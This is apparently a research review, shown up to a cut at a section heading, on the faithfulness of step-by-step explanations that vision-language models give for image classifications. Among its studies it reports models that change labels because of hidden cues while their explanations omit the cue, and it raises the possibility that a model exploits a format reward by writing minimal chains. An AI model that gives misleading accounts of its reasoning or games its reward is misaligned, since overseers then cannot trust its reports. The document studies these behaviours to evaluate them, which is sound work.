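# Faithfulness of step-by-step explanations from vision-language models in image classification

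## What the explanations are and when one counts as faithful

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one of several classes, such as species of bird. A vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input, can classify a picture and write out the steps that seem to lead to the class. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, shortened here to "chain".

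A chain of thought can read well and still inaccurately describe what produced the model's label. Readers nonetheless tend to take it as an account of why the model gave that label, and much research does the same. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. They estimated that 217 make central claims that hold only if the chain reflects the model's internal computation. Among medical papers, the estimate was 14 of 35.

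### From image to label

A typical VLM has three parts. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A connecting network converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same format as the tokens (words and pieces of words) that a language model reads. The language model processes the visual tokens and the text of the prompt as one sequence. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an 896 × 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches, and averaging the vectors of neighboring patches leaves 256 visual tokens. Each token represents a square of 56 × 56 pixels.

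Other models differ in how they combine images and text. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of patch features into one token and adds features from three levels of the encoder to the first layers of the language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, places the image vectors in the context like the embeddings of any other tokens. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) notes that the later Qwen3.5 was trained on mixed sequences of text, images and video from the start. In all of these models, every word the model writes can draw directly on the visual tokens, but the design doesn't ensure that the word "crest" depends on the patches that show a crest, or that the label depends on the word "crest".

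A conventional classifier has one output per class. A VLM writes a class name as text, and someone has to map that text onto the list of classes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared three set-ups:

- **Multiple choice:** the prompt offers a few options, one of them right.
- **Closed world:** the prompt lists every class in the dataset, which for the standard ImageNet collection means 1,000 names.
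- **Open world:** the prompt lists no classes, and a text encoder matches the model's free answer to the nearest class name.

When given a long list of classes, models sometimes answer with a name that is not on it. Matching such answers to the nearest listed class, instead of marking them wrong, raised the accuracy of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, from 43.4% to 52.7%. Accuracy fell by 10 to 15% when the wrong options came from classes that a strong classifier tends to confuse with the right one, compared with random options. Similar options also require more specific explanations, since almost any visible feature separates a bird from a teapot, but far fewer separate two red birds.

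VLMs were once poor at image classification. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (2024) showed that they were much less accurate than CLIP, an older image-text matching model, even though many of them use CLIP as their encoder. The encoded image contained the necessary information, but a model could name a class correctly only if its training had covered that class well enough. Kisel and colleagues attribute part of the gap to scoring and faulty labels. On the original labels of 625 ImageNet classes, a 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 76.4%, compared with 90.1% for the best conventional classifier. On corrected labels, the scores were 82.4% and 90.0%.

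### What a chain adds

Here $x$ is the image, $q$ the prompt, $r$ the chain and $y$ the label. A VLM that answers directly draws the label from $p(y \mid x, q)$. In the explanation-first order, the model draws a chain from $p(r \mid x, q)$ and then a label from $p(y \mid x, q, r)$. In the answer-first order, the model draws the label from $p(y \mid x, q)$ and then writes an explanation that depends on $x$, $q$ and $y$.

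In the explanation-first order, the chain becomes part of the input for predicting the label. This can help because the model can split a problem into smaller ones and build on its intermediate results. But $p(y \mid x, q, r)$ is also conditioned on the image $x$, so the model can compute the label from the image and ignore the chain. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a language model producing a chain before its answer does not show that the chain causes the answer.

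### Correct, grounded, plausible, faithful

This report's running example is a hypothetical photograph of a northern cardinal, a bird with red feathers and a crest, sitting in snow. The other likely labels are the scarlet tanager, which also has red feathers but has black wings and no crest, and the blue jay, which has a crest but blue feathers. Suppose that in the model's training pictures, a red bird in snow was nearly always a cardinal. The model answers "northern cardinal" and explains that the bird has red feathers and a crest.

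A label is *correct* if it matches the true class. A statement is *grounded* if it is true of the image, whether or not the model used it. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports the factors that drove the prediction, and *plausible* if a person finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

If the label did depend on the red feathers and the crest, the model's answer has all four properties. Suppose instead that it depended on the red feathers and the snow. The model would then still answer "northern cardinal" if the crest were erased from the photograph, but would answer "scarlet tanager" if the snow were replaced with summer leaves. The label would still be correct, both statements would be grounded and a birdwatcher would find the explanation convincing, but it would be unfaithful. The text is identical in both cases, so reading it can't distinguish them.

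An explanation can also be faithful when it lacks other desirable properties. Suppose the model misidentifies shaded wings as black, fails to detect the crest, and answers "scarlet tanager" because of black wings and no crest. If it gives exactly those reasons, its explanation is faithful, even though the label is wrong and both statements are ungrounded. The explanation also shows an engineer where the error lies. Similarly, if the model writes that a bird is a cardinal because it is red and in snow, the explanation may be faithful, though few birdwatchers would accept that reason.

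### Where the distinction comes from

Written explanations of image classes predate today's VLMs. In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues built a system that predicted a bird's species and then wrote a sentence based on the image and the predicted species. Training rewarded sentences that let a second network guess the species. A caption such as "a red bird on a branch" would get little reward, since it fits both tanagers and cardinals. Hendricks and colleagues distinguished "introspection" explanations, which describe how a model determines its output, from "justification" explanations, which describe how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justification because it may be more useful to non-experts. They required each sentence to be true of the image and specific to the class. Both requirements concern the bird and its species, so a sentence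 can meet them regardless of what the classifier computed.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept conflating plausibility with faithfulness, and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The judge may be worst off if the explanation is convincing but unfaithful. They also imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust explanations that highlight punctuation, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

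It follows from Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people's ratings of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because people cannot see what drove the model, which is why they need an explanation. Reference answers written by people cannot measure it either, because they record how a person would decide. Jacovi and Goldberg also advised against a yes-or-no verdict, since every explanation simplifies and will therefore fail in some case. They preferred to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

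There is some direct evidence that plausibility and faithfulness diverge in practice. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) reports an experiment on text-only models in which researchers removed the content of single steps from a model's parameters. The steps that most influenced the prediction did not seem plausible to people. For VLMs, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) make the same distinction in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*. They require that if an explanation cites a concept as decisive, a minimal change to that concept in the image should change the output predictably.

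Barez and colleagues offer a more detailed standard with four conditions. Each step must be causally relevant, meaning that negating it would affect the answer. The answer must depend on the reasoning. The chain must be complete, leaving out no critical factor, though it need not spell out every internal computation. And it must be sound, meaning that its steps follow the norms of good reasoning. Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, yet they also grant that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly. The mistaken tanager answer above is an example of such reasoning, so the definition used here leaves soundness out. The definition also leaves room for answer-first explanations, which come too late to have caused the label but can still name the right factors.

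### Three causal pictures

Whether an explanation is faithful depends on what caused what inside the model. Three simple pictures cover most of the discussion.

The image, the chain and the label can be related in three ways. In the first, the model produces the chain from the image and the label from the chain. It writes "red feathers, crest", and those words lead to "northern cardinal". In the second, the model produces the chain and the label separately from the image, so the chain describes the image but doesn't affect the label. In the third, a cue leads to the label, and the chain justifies that label after the fact. A cue is something in the input that points to an answer without being evidence for it, such as a written hint or a typical background. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) give an example of the third in *Beyond What They Say*. The model Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly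 reported that an eight-sided polygon was purple. When they added a written hint or marks in the image pointing to "red", it reported red as if the image showed it, and its chain did not mention the cue.

The pictures make different predictions about what happens to the label "northern cardinal":

| Causal picture | Turn the bird into a tanager, keep the old chain | Keep the image, rewrite the chain to say "black wings, no crest" | Keep the bird, switch the cue to favor "scarlet tanager" |
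|---|---|---|---|
| Image drives chain, chain drives label | Label stays | Label changes to tanager | Label stays |
| Image drives chain and label separately | Label changes to tanager | Label stays | Label stays |
| Cue drives label, chain rationalises | Label stays | Label stays, if the cue acts directly | Label changes, and a new chain argues for the tanager |

Editing the image and letting the model write a new chain can't distinguish between the first two accounts, because under both, the chain and the label should now point to the tanager. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change the text while keeping the image fixed, or change the image while keeping the text fixed.

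Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, ran interventions of this kind on text-only models, changing either the chain or the instructions while holding the other fixed. On long additions, corrupting the chain lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, while inserting a wrong suggested answer into the instructions lowered it to 22.8%. On math word problems, corrupting the chain lowered the same model's accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, and the wrong suggestion had no significant effect. On multiplication, both the chain and the instructions influenced the answer, which Bao and colleagues call full connection. The causal structure therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

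Two studies from 2023 opened this line of work, both on text-only models. Turpin and colleagues arranged multiple-choice prompts so that the right answer was always in the same position. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, with accuracy falling by as much as 36%, and the pattern never appeared in their chains. Lanham and colleagues cut chains short or planted mistakes in them, and found that the effect varied greatly by task. Cutting the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. They suggest that a model relies on its chain when it cannot do the task without one. On the easiest science questions, accuracy was 96% with or without a chain, while on the algebra problems a chain raised it from 28% to 43%. If that holds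 for images, chains for everyday classification are worrying because a VLM can often name the object without writing any steps.

Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models produced less faithful chains on most of the tasks they tested. But *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a later evaluation of 12 open models in which training method predicted faithfulness scores better than size did. The scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

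None of these tests observes the model's reasoning directly. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that they measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs agree when someone alters the input. A faithful explanation should pass, but an unfaithful one could too, because separate computations might produce the answer and the explanation and still agree. A failure is also disputable evidence of unfaithfulness, because a model can hardly be expected to mention a bias in the prompt that it did not recognise. The causal pictures have a similar limitation. Rahimiakbar and colleagues note that an unmentioned hint can influence a prediction through the chain. Rewriting that chain would then change the label, as in the first picture, even though the explanation omits the hint. Conversely, a chain that had no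 effect on the label may still happen to name the right features.

### Where training explanations could come from

Hardly any good explanations exist for training models to explain their image classifications better. Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, found no collection of written reasoning made for this task. Existing collections mostly cover relations between objects, whereas telling a cardinal from a tanager depends on the parts and colors of a single object. Labeling such properties takes experts, as Hendricks and colleagues point out, and each new class may require revising the list of properties.

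Even the best-known bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), has no sentences written to explain a classification. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and other researchers later collected five sentences describing the bird in each photograph. A network that Hendricks and colleagues trained to guess the species from these sentences alone was right 22% of the time. CUB also has attribute labels, but they are noisy enough that some researchers replace them with a majority vote per species. A cardinal whose crest is hidden behind a leaf then still gets the label "crest", which is true of the species but ungrounded for the photograph.

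More human explanations would ease the shortage but would not make models faithful. Training by imitation raises the probability of the sentence that a person wrote. A model that recognises cardinals by the crest and one that recognises them by the snow can both learn to write "it has red feathers and a crest", and the training objective will score them equally because it contains no term for what drove the label. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise conclude that training text generators on human explanations favors plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness. Training on chains may also change what a model relies on, but that has to be tested. In text-only experiments by Bao and colleagues, examples in the prompt strengthened the link from chain to answer, while fine-tuning on demonstrations and on human feedback weakened it.

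Researchers usually work around the shortage with *weak supervision*, which means training on signals that are cheaper and less exact than a human-written explanation for each image, such as class labels, scores from a smaller model or a handful of sample explanations. For example, the WISE method of Jiang and colleagues automatically builds step-by-step explanations from class labels and concept scores. A *concept* is a visual property that one can name and check, such as "red feathers", and a *concept bank* is the fixed list of concepts for a dataset. Weak supervision can make a model more likely to produce statements that are true of the image and separate the classes. Like human explanations, however, these signals do not by themselves show what the model used to classify the image.

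The most common source of concept scores is *CLIP*, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced. CLIP has an image encoder $I$ and a text encoder $T$, which turn a picture and a phrase into vectors of the same length. Training on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, a figure given in *CLIPure* (2025), pulled the vectors of matching pairs together. The score of an image $x$ for a phrase $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

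$$s(x, c) = \frac{I(x) \cdot T(c)}{\lVert I(x) \rVert \, \lVert T(c) \rVert}$$

To classify, CLIP compares the image with "a photo of a northern cardinal", "a photo of a scarlet tanager" and so on, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To score concepts, one swaps in phrases such as "a crest" or "black wings". These scores cost almost nothing, but Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, warns that they may not reflect what a particular image contains. A high score for "crest" could simply mean that the picture looks like a cardinal. (Many papers count CLIP itself as a vision-language model. Here the term is reserved for models that write text.)

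A *concept bottleneck model* (CBM) is a classifier that first scores named concepts and then computes the label from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the image to concepts and $f$ maps concepts to the label. Suppose, with invented weights, that $f$ adds up these scores:

- cardinal = 2 × red + 2 × crest − 3 × black wings
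- tanager = 2 × red − 2 × crest + 3 × black wings
- blue jay = 3 × blue + 1 × crest

For the photograph, red and crest are 1 and the rest 0, so the cardinal wins with 4 points against 0 for the tanager and 1 for the jay. If a user sets crest to 0 and black wings to 1, the tanager wins with 5 points against −1 and 0 for the other two. The first causal picture therefore holds by construction, with concepts in place of the chain. Koh and colleagues contrast this with a network that predicts concepts and label side by side from the same image. Editing a concept in that network doesn't change the label, which matches the second picture. On CUB, the bottleneck was somewhat less accurate than a standard network. Their best CBM got the species wrong for 19.9% of images, against 17.5% for the standard network.

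The guarantee covers only the step from concepts to label. It does not ensure that the unit named "crest" responds to crests, and *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Park describes a related problem called leakage. If the model passes on probabilities instead of yes-or-no values, a score for "crest" can carry extra information about the species, and the label may depend on that information. Strict yes-or-no concepts limit leakage but often reduce accuracy further. CBMs with manual concept labels are also expensive to train, and the versions that avoid this expense by using CLIP scores inherit CLIP's errors about single images. A VLM that learns to write out a CBM's concepts in sentences lacks even the partial guarantee, since its label can still draw on the visual tokens directly.

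## Deciding whether the model explains before the label, after it, or not at all

Anyone who wants explanations from a VLM first has to decide whether the model writes them before or after the label. A label-only prompt asks for no explanation, so there is none to check, but its results give a baseline for both set-ups.

An explanation can affect the label only if the model writes it first, and even then it may not. A model that has already answered "northern cardinal" has that label as input when it explains, so it could write "it has red feathers and a crest" from general knowledge of cardinals rather than from the image.

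With many current models, a reply that opens with the label may still follow a long hidden chain of reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) report in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that flagship language models no longer let users switch reasoning off.

### Changing only the order

Liang, Rippe and colleagues at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) tested the effect of order alone in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision–Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*. They asked two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, for an answer and a short explanation in a fixed format, and varied only which came first. None of their three test sets is an image classification dataset. A-OKVQA asks questions about pictures that require general knowledge, and Winoground requires matching two similar images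 with two similar captions. The closest to classification is e-SNLI-VE, where the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither.

Neither order was better overall. On the easier A-OKVQA questions, Qwen scored 86.2% explanation-first and 87.8% answer-first. On the 70 hard ones, it scored 80.0% explanation-first and 75.7% answer-first, a difference of three questions. The largest gap on e-SNLI-VE was for contradictions, where Qwen's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 79.2 explanation-first and 52.1 answer-first. LLaVA did better answer-first, scoring 75.6 compared with 62.4 explanation-first.

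On Winoground, Qwen found the right image for the first caption 71.5% of the time when it explained first and 42.5% when it answered first. For the second caption, the figures were 55.5% and 82.5%. Averaged over both captions, accuracy was almost the same, at 63.5% and 62.5%. The order seems to have changed which image the model tended to pick more than how well it matched images to captions.

Liang and colleagues also measured how often the two orders gave the same answer:

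$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y_{\text{answer-first}}(x_i) = y_{\text{explanation-first}}(x_i)\,\right]$$

They treat agreement between the two orders as a test of faithfulness, which is doubtful. They argue that the order should barely matter if explanations reflect the model's reasoning, and that large differences mean the explanations are not causally tied to the decision. But if a chain drives the label, moving it after the label should change some labels, while a model that ignores its chain will tend to give the same label in both orders and score close to 100%. High consistency can also come from a fixed bias. When LLaVA had to find the image for the second Winoground caption, its answers in the two orders agreed 98.7% of the time but were right 0.8% of the time, because it nearly always chose the first image.

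Fine-tuning on explanations made answer-first and explanation-first responses agree more often. For contradictions, Qwen's consistency rose from 58.1% to 93.5%. But when asked to answer before explaining, the fine-tuned LLaVA said some orange vehicles at an airport were for "air traffic" and then explained that they were passenger shuttles.

Liang and colleagues also found that, before fine-tuning, explaining first produced more replies that their software could not parse, such as "none of the options". Some of the accuracy differences may come from these failures.

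### Chains in fine-grained classification

*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) tests classification itself on four datasets whose classes look alike: 100 aircraft types, 102 flowers, 196 car models and 37 pet breeds. The models had to name the class without a list to choose from, either directly or after reasoning step by step. The table shows accuracy in percent for the five models that were not specially trained to reason.

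| Model | All four datasets, label only | All four datasets, chain | Pets, label only | Pets, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60.5 | 55.9 | 56.4 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.2 | 57.8 | 51.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.7 | 51.8 | 52.5 | 62.4 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 28.9 | 26.8 | 48.1 | 50.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 29.3 | 25.9 | 37.6 | 42.8 |

Every model was less accurate on average with a chain of thought. The largest drop was on cars, where Qwen2-VL-2B fell from 82.6% to 56.8%. On Oxford-Pets, however, all five models gained, three of them by about 10 points. Zhu and colleagues don't explain these gains, and incorrectly write that accuracy fell on all the datasets.

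The scoring may account for some of these swings. An answer counted as right if it contained the true name or the true name contained it. "Dodge" would therefore count as right for "2007 Dodge Dakota Club Cab", so a prompt that leads to vaguer names can raise the score without improving recognition.

Studies of other visual tasks found similar losses. In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), chain-of-thought reasoning lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 83.4% to 79.2% on questions about charts, but only from 86.3% to 85.7% on questions about scenes of simple objects. *Learning to Group and Order* (2026) reports that the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL also did worse with it on image, 3D and video tasks, and that the 3B version's score dropped more.

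### What training does to the chain

In *reinforcement fine-tuning*, a model writes several responses to the same image, a program scores each one, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B this way on four images per class. A response received one reward for using the right format and another for giving the right label, and neither depended on the content of the step-by-step explanation.

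On all four datasets, the chains were shorter after training than before, which Zhu and colleagues call "reasoning collapse". The model may have dropped text that didn't help it classify. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that it may have been exploiting the reward, since a minimal chain meets the format requirement as well as a thoughtful one.

To separate length from the rest, they added a reward for keeping the chain's length $L$, counted in characters, within set bounds:

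$$R_{\text{len}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L_{\min} \le L \le L_{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Zhu and colleagues raised the bounds on chain length in steps from 0–20 characters to 60–80, and accuracy fell as the chains got longer, an effect they named the "Cost of Thinking". But all of these chains are very short. "Red feathers, crest" takes 19 characters, and "red feathers, crest, thick orange bill, black face around the bill" takes 66. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about chains that compare a cardinal with a tanager over several sentences. A model that has to fill 60 characters may also pad its chain, and they acknowledge that they did not study the quality of the chains during this training.

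Zhu and colleagues tested whether better chains would remove the loss in accuracy. They had GPT-4o write chains of up to 100 words for the training images, then fine-tuned one copy of the same small model to imitate those chains and another on the labels alone. Across four datasets, the label-only copy averaged 80.2% and the chain-trained copy 72.0%. Most of that gap comes from cars, where the scores were 80.0% and 52.3%. On the other three datasets, the averages were 80.2% and 78.6%, and on flowers and pets the two copies were within half a point of each other.

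GPT-4o wrote these chains after receiving the correct label along with the image, so it was justifying a known answer. The small model then learned to write such justifications before it had an answer. Other kinds of training explanations may behave differently. For example, the explanations that Jiang and colleagues built from concepts in WISE slightly improved accuracy.

ReFine-RFT, the most accurate system that Zhu and colleagues built, combines the length limit with finer-grained rewards for the label. Its accuracy averaged 86.5% with a chain prompt and 85.2% with a label-only prompt, so asking for a chain did not in itself reduce accuracy. But the limit was 10 characters, the length of "red, crest", which leaves almost no explanation for someone who needs one.

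In *To Think or Not To Think*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) removed the reasoning chain from reinforcement fine-tuning. They told the model to output only the answer and rewarded it only if the output matched the correct answer exactly. They report that this beat training with chains on few-shot classification. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, however, the method did no better than a similar one with chains, scoring 71.2% against 71.4% on flowers and 86.1% against 86.1% on pets.

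Li and colleagues also trained models to answer first and explain afterwards. On CV-Bench, a set of questions about counting, position, depth and distance, a 2B model reached 70.4% when it explained first, 73.7% when it answered first and 76.8% when it gave only the answer. For a 7B model, the same three set-ups came within 1.3 points of one another. Training without chains took less than a quarter of the time. On math problems with pictures, by contrast, the 7B model did better with chains, scoring 64.6% against 59.1%. (Some of its chains ended in a different answer from the one it then gave.)

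Li and colleagues let models choose for each question whether to think, but each model settled on either always thinking or never thinking. On math, the 2B model stopped thinking, while the 7B model continued to think.

Switching chains off after training can have a different effect from omitting them during training. *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the aircraft dataset with and without a chain. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 47.6% with a chain and 55.5% without. After reinforcement fine-tuning with chains, it scored 83.3% with a chain and 63.6% without. Adding a reward for longer responses hurt its aircraft classification but helped on spatial questions. Li and colleagues found instead that, on CV-Bench and visual puzzles, models trained with chains improved when the experimenters switched off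 the chain by inserting an empty one, though they still did worse than models trained without chains.

Some later work on classification omits the chain of thought by default. *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (He, Tan and Peng, 2026) does so for species recognition, citing Li and colleagues. The paper also mentions a counterexample, Fine-R1, which learned to reason from a few images per category and outperformed strong CLIP-type models.

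### More formal explanations

The form of an explanation matters as well as its length. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, asked four models to classify an image into one of two, three or four classes, after seeing one or five labeled examples of each. The images came from datasets of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. The models received no training, and their prompts asked for one of five formats:

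- **Label only:** no explanation.
- **Plain language:** a brief explanation of why the visible evidence supports the class.
- **Feature list:** the smallest sufficient set of visible features, as short phrases.
- **Rules:** the image's features, an IF–THEN rule for each class, and the rule that applies.
- **Axioms:** statements in description logic, a formal language for defining classes.

For the running example, an axiom might be Cardinal ≡ hasVisualFeature(red feathers) ⊓ hasVisualFeature(crest), meaning that a bird is a cardinal exactly when it has both features. In all four formats with explanations, the prompt placed the explanation before the label.

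| Format | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | Llama 4 Scout | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.9 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 88.5 | 93.8 |
| Plain language | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Feature list | 96.9 | 93.1 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 |
| Rules | 95.8 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 86.5 | 92.3 |
| Axioms | 96.2 | 92.4 | 83.0 | 88.9 | 90.1 |

Mean accuracy fell with each step toward formality, from 93.8% to 90.1%, and Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that explaining is harder than predicting alone. The results for individual models support a narrower conclusion, because most of the drop came from Qwen3 VL 8B. It lost 12.1 points between the first row and the last, mostly in the final step from rules to axioms, while none of the other three models moved by more than 2. Without Qwen, the mean would have gone from 93.3% to 92.5%, a small drop next to standard errors of one to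 two points per cell. Plain-language explanations barely lowered accuracy on average, and Llama 4 Scout was slightly more accurate with them.

A *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's output, rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Feature lists and rules did best on most of them. All four formats scored between 4.40 and 4.81 for being true of the image. (Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues use "textual groundedness" to mean whether the explanation covers all the important things in the image, not whether it is true of the image.) Axioms scored much lower than the other formats on coverage (2.31, against at least 3.62) and logical coherence (2.97, against at least 4.72). Qwen's axioms scored 1.06 for coverage and 1.09 for specificity, so they contained hardly any concrete description of the image.

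To check the judge's scores, three researchers scored 192 of the explanations by hand. The rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.66 for whether an explanation names features that distinguish the class from the alternatives, but only 0.38 for whether its claims are true of the image. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues attribute the lower correlation to most explanations scoring near 5, which left little variation to rank.

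Explanations that named distinguishing features tended to accompany correct labels. The rank correlation between the score for naming these features and accuracy was 0.30 to 0.35 for the three less formal formats and 0.21 for axioms. No other quality was clearly linked to accuracy in all four formats. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest that a model that has found the distinguishing evidence can both classify the image and explain the label.

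The correlation would also appear if the explanations had no effect on the labels. A clear photograph makes it easier both to name the bird and to describe its crest. If a model calls a cardinal a scarlet tanager, the photograph will show few features that point to a tanager, so the judge will tend to give wrong answers lower scores. A high score for distinguishing features is therefore a reason to trust the label somewhat more, but it doesn't show that the model used those features.

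### From accuracy to faithfulness

If a model scores the same with and without a chain, it doesn't need the chain to reach that score. It may still use the chain when one is present, so these accuracy figures don't show whether the chain is faithful.

Equal scores can also hide many changed labels. Let $b$ be the share of images where adding the chain turns a wrong label into a right one, and $h$ the share where it turns a right label into a wrong one. Then

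$$\text{accuracy with chain} - \text{accuracy without chain} = b - h$$

If $b$ and $h$ are both 10%, accuracy stays the same even though the chain affected at least a fifth of the labels. Liang and colleagues found a similar case. For pairs where the picture neither supports nor contradicts the sentence, Qwen's F1 score was 55.1 in one order and 54.1 in the other, yet about 30% of the answers differed between the two orders. Comparing labels image by image is therefore more informative than comparing averages. When the model's output is random, it also helps to run the same prompt twice to see how many labels change by chance.

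A drop in accuracy is more informative. If adding a chain reliably makes a model less accurate, and nothing else differs, the chain must be influencing some labels. The same is true of a reliable gain, such as the one on Oxford-Pets. But a chain prompt also changes the instructions, the length of the reply and the way software extracts the answer, so the change in accuracy may not come from the chain itself.

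*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested several of these alternatives on spatial questions, such as which of two shapes is in front. Reasoning chains significantly lowered the accuracy of six of eight open models. Neutral filler of the same length, placed in a separate turn of the conversation, left all eight within 2.3 points of their accuracy when answering directly. Showing the image again after the chain recovered at most 0.8 points. The loss therefore came from the content of the chains.

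Zhang then removed the conclusion from each model's chain of reasoning and swapped the image for one with the opposite answer. On a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the image, seven open models scored between 2 and 9 with their chains and up to 77 without them. Once a model had written which shape was in front, it mostly answered from its own text, which is consistent with the chain causing the label.

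None of the six larger commercial models that Zhang tested lost accuracy from writing a chain of thought, and three, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, followed the new image when it contradicted their text. Zhu and colleagues measured losses in models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so those losses may not carry over to the strongest current models. Zhang's results are for overlapping shapes, though, and may not hold for birds or cars.

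Proof that an explanation influenced the label does not show that the explanation is faithful. Qwen's axioms seem to have changed many labels, but they contained almost nothing specific about the images, so a reader could not learn from them why the labels changed. A chain can also influence the label while omitting the snow that prompted it. A chain that lowers accuracy may still be entirely faithful, like the one that led to the mistaken tanager answer.

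The label-only baseline needs checking too, because models can write out their reasoning even when told not to. Ariel and colleagues told 29 open language models to show no working, and the models still answered at length a third of the time. For the most accurate of the 36 models in their study, a chain added 2.7 points over the answers the model gave when asked to show no working, but 16.0 points over the answers it gave when they started the answer for it and cut it off after a few words. Zhu and colleagues found that R1-OneVision, a VLM trained to reason, also wrote chains under the label-only prompt.

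*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) includes a useful control that keeps the instruction to reason but makes the reply begin with "Answer:", leaving no room for a chain of reasoning. Comparing this with an ordinary chain separates the effect of the written text from the effect of the instruction. *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision–Language Models* (2026) does something similar by adding "Let me think step by step." and reading off the label immediately.

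### Which order to choose

If only the label matters, a label-only prompt is the sensible default for small open models, but the gains from asking for explanations on Oxford-Pets are a reason to try both approaches on one's own images.

If users need an explanation but the label must stay accurate, the model can give the label first. In models without hidden reasoning, the explanation then can't affect the label, and the reply is easier to parse. The explanation is a hypothesis about what drove the label. Researchers can test it by changing the image but not by changing the explanation, because the label comes first. Training a model to write explanations after the label can still affect its labels, because it changes the parameters that produce them.

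Explaining first makes sense when the explanation is meant to influence the label, for instance so that an expert can correct "black wings" and see whether the label changes. Plain sentences or short feature lists are safer than formal logic, at least for a model like Qwen3 VL 8B. Anyone who uses this order should report accuracy with and without the explanation, as well as how many individual labels change when it is left out.

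## Building explanations from class labels with concept scores and decision trees

The WISE method of Jiang and colleagues automatically produces example explanations for training a VLM. It starts from a concept bank and photographs with class labels. Small models identify which concepts each photograph shows, and WISE selects a few that distinguish the photograph's class from the others. A program turns these concepts into sentences, and the VLM learns to write similar sentences about new photographs.

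*Weak-to-strong generalization* motivates the use of small models. It means training a powerful model on signals from a weaker one to bring out abilities the powerful model already has. The weak model here is a version of CLIP with about 5% as many parameters as the VLM. If the VLM can already recognize crests and wing colors, it may only need to learn which of them to mention and in what order.

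### Marking the concepts in each photograph

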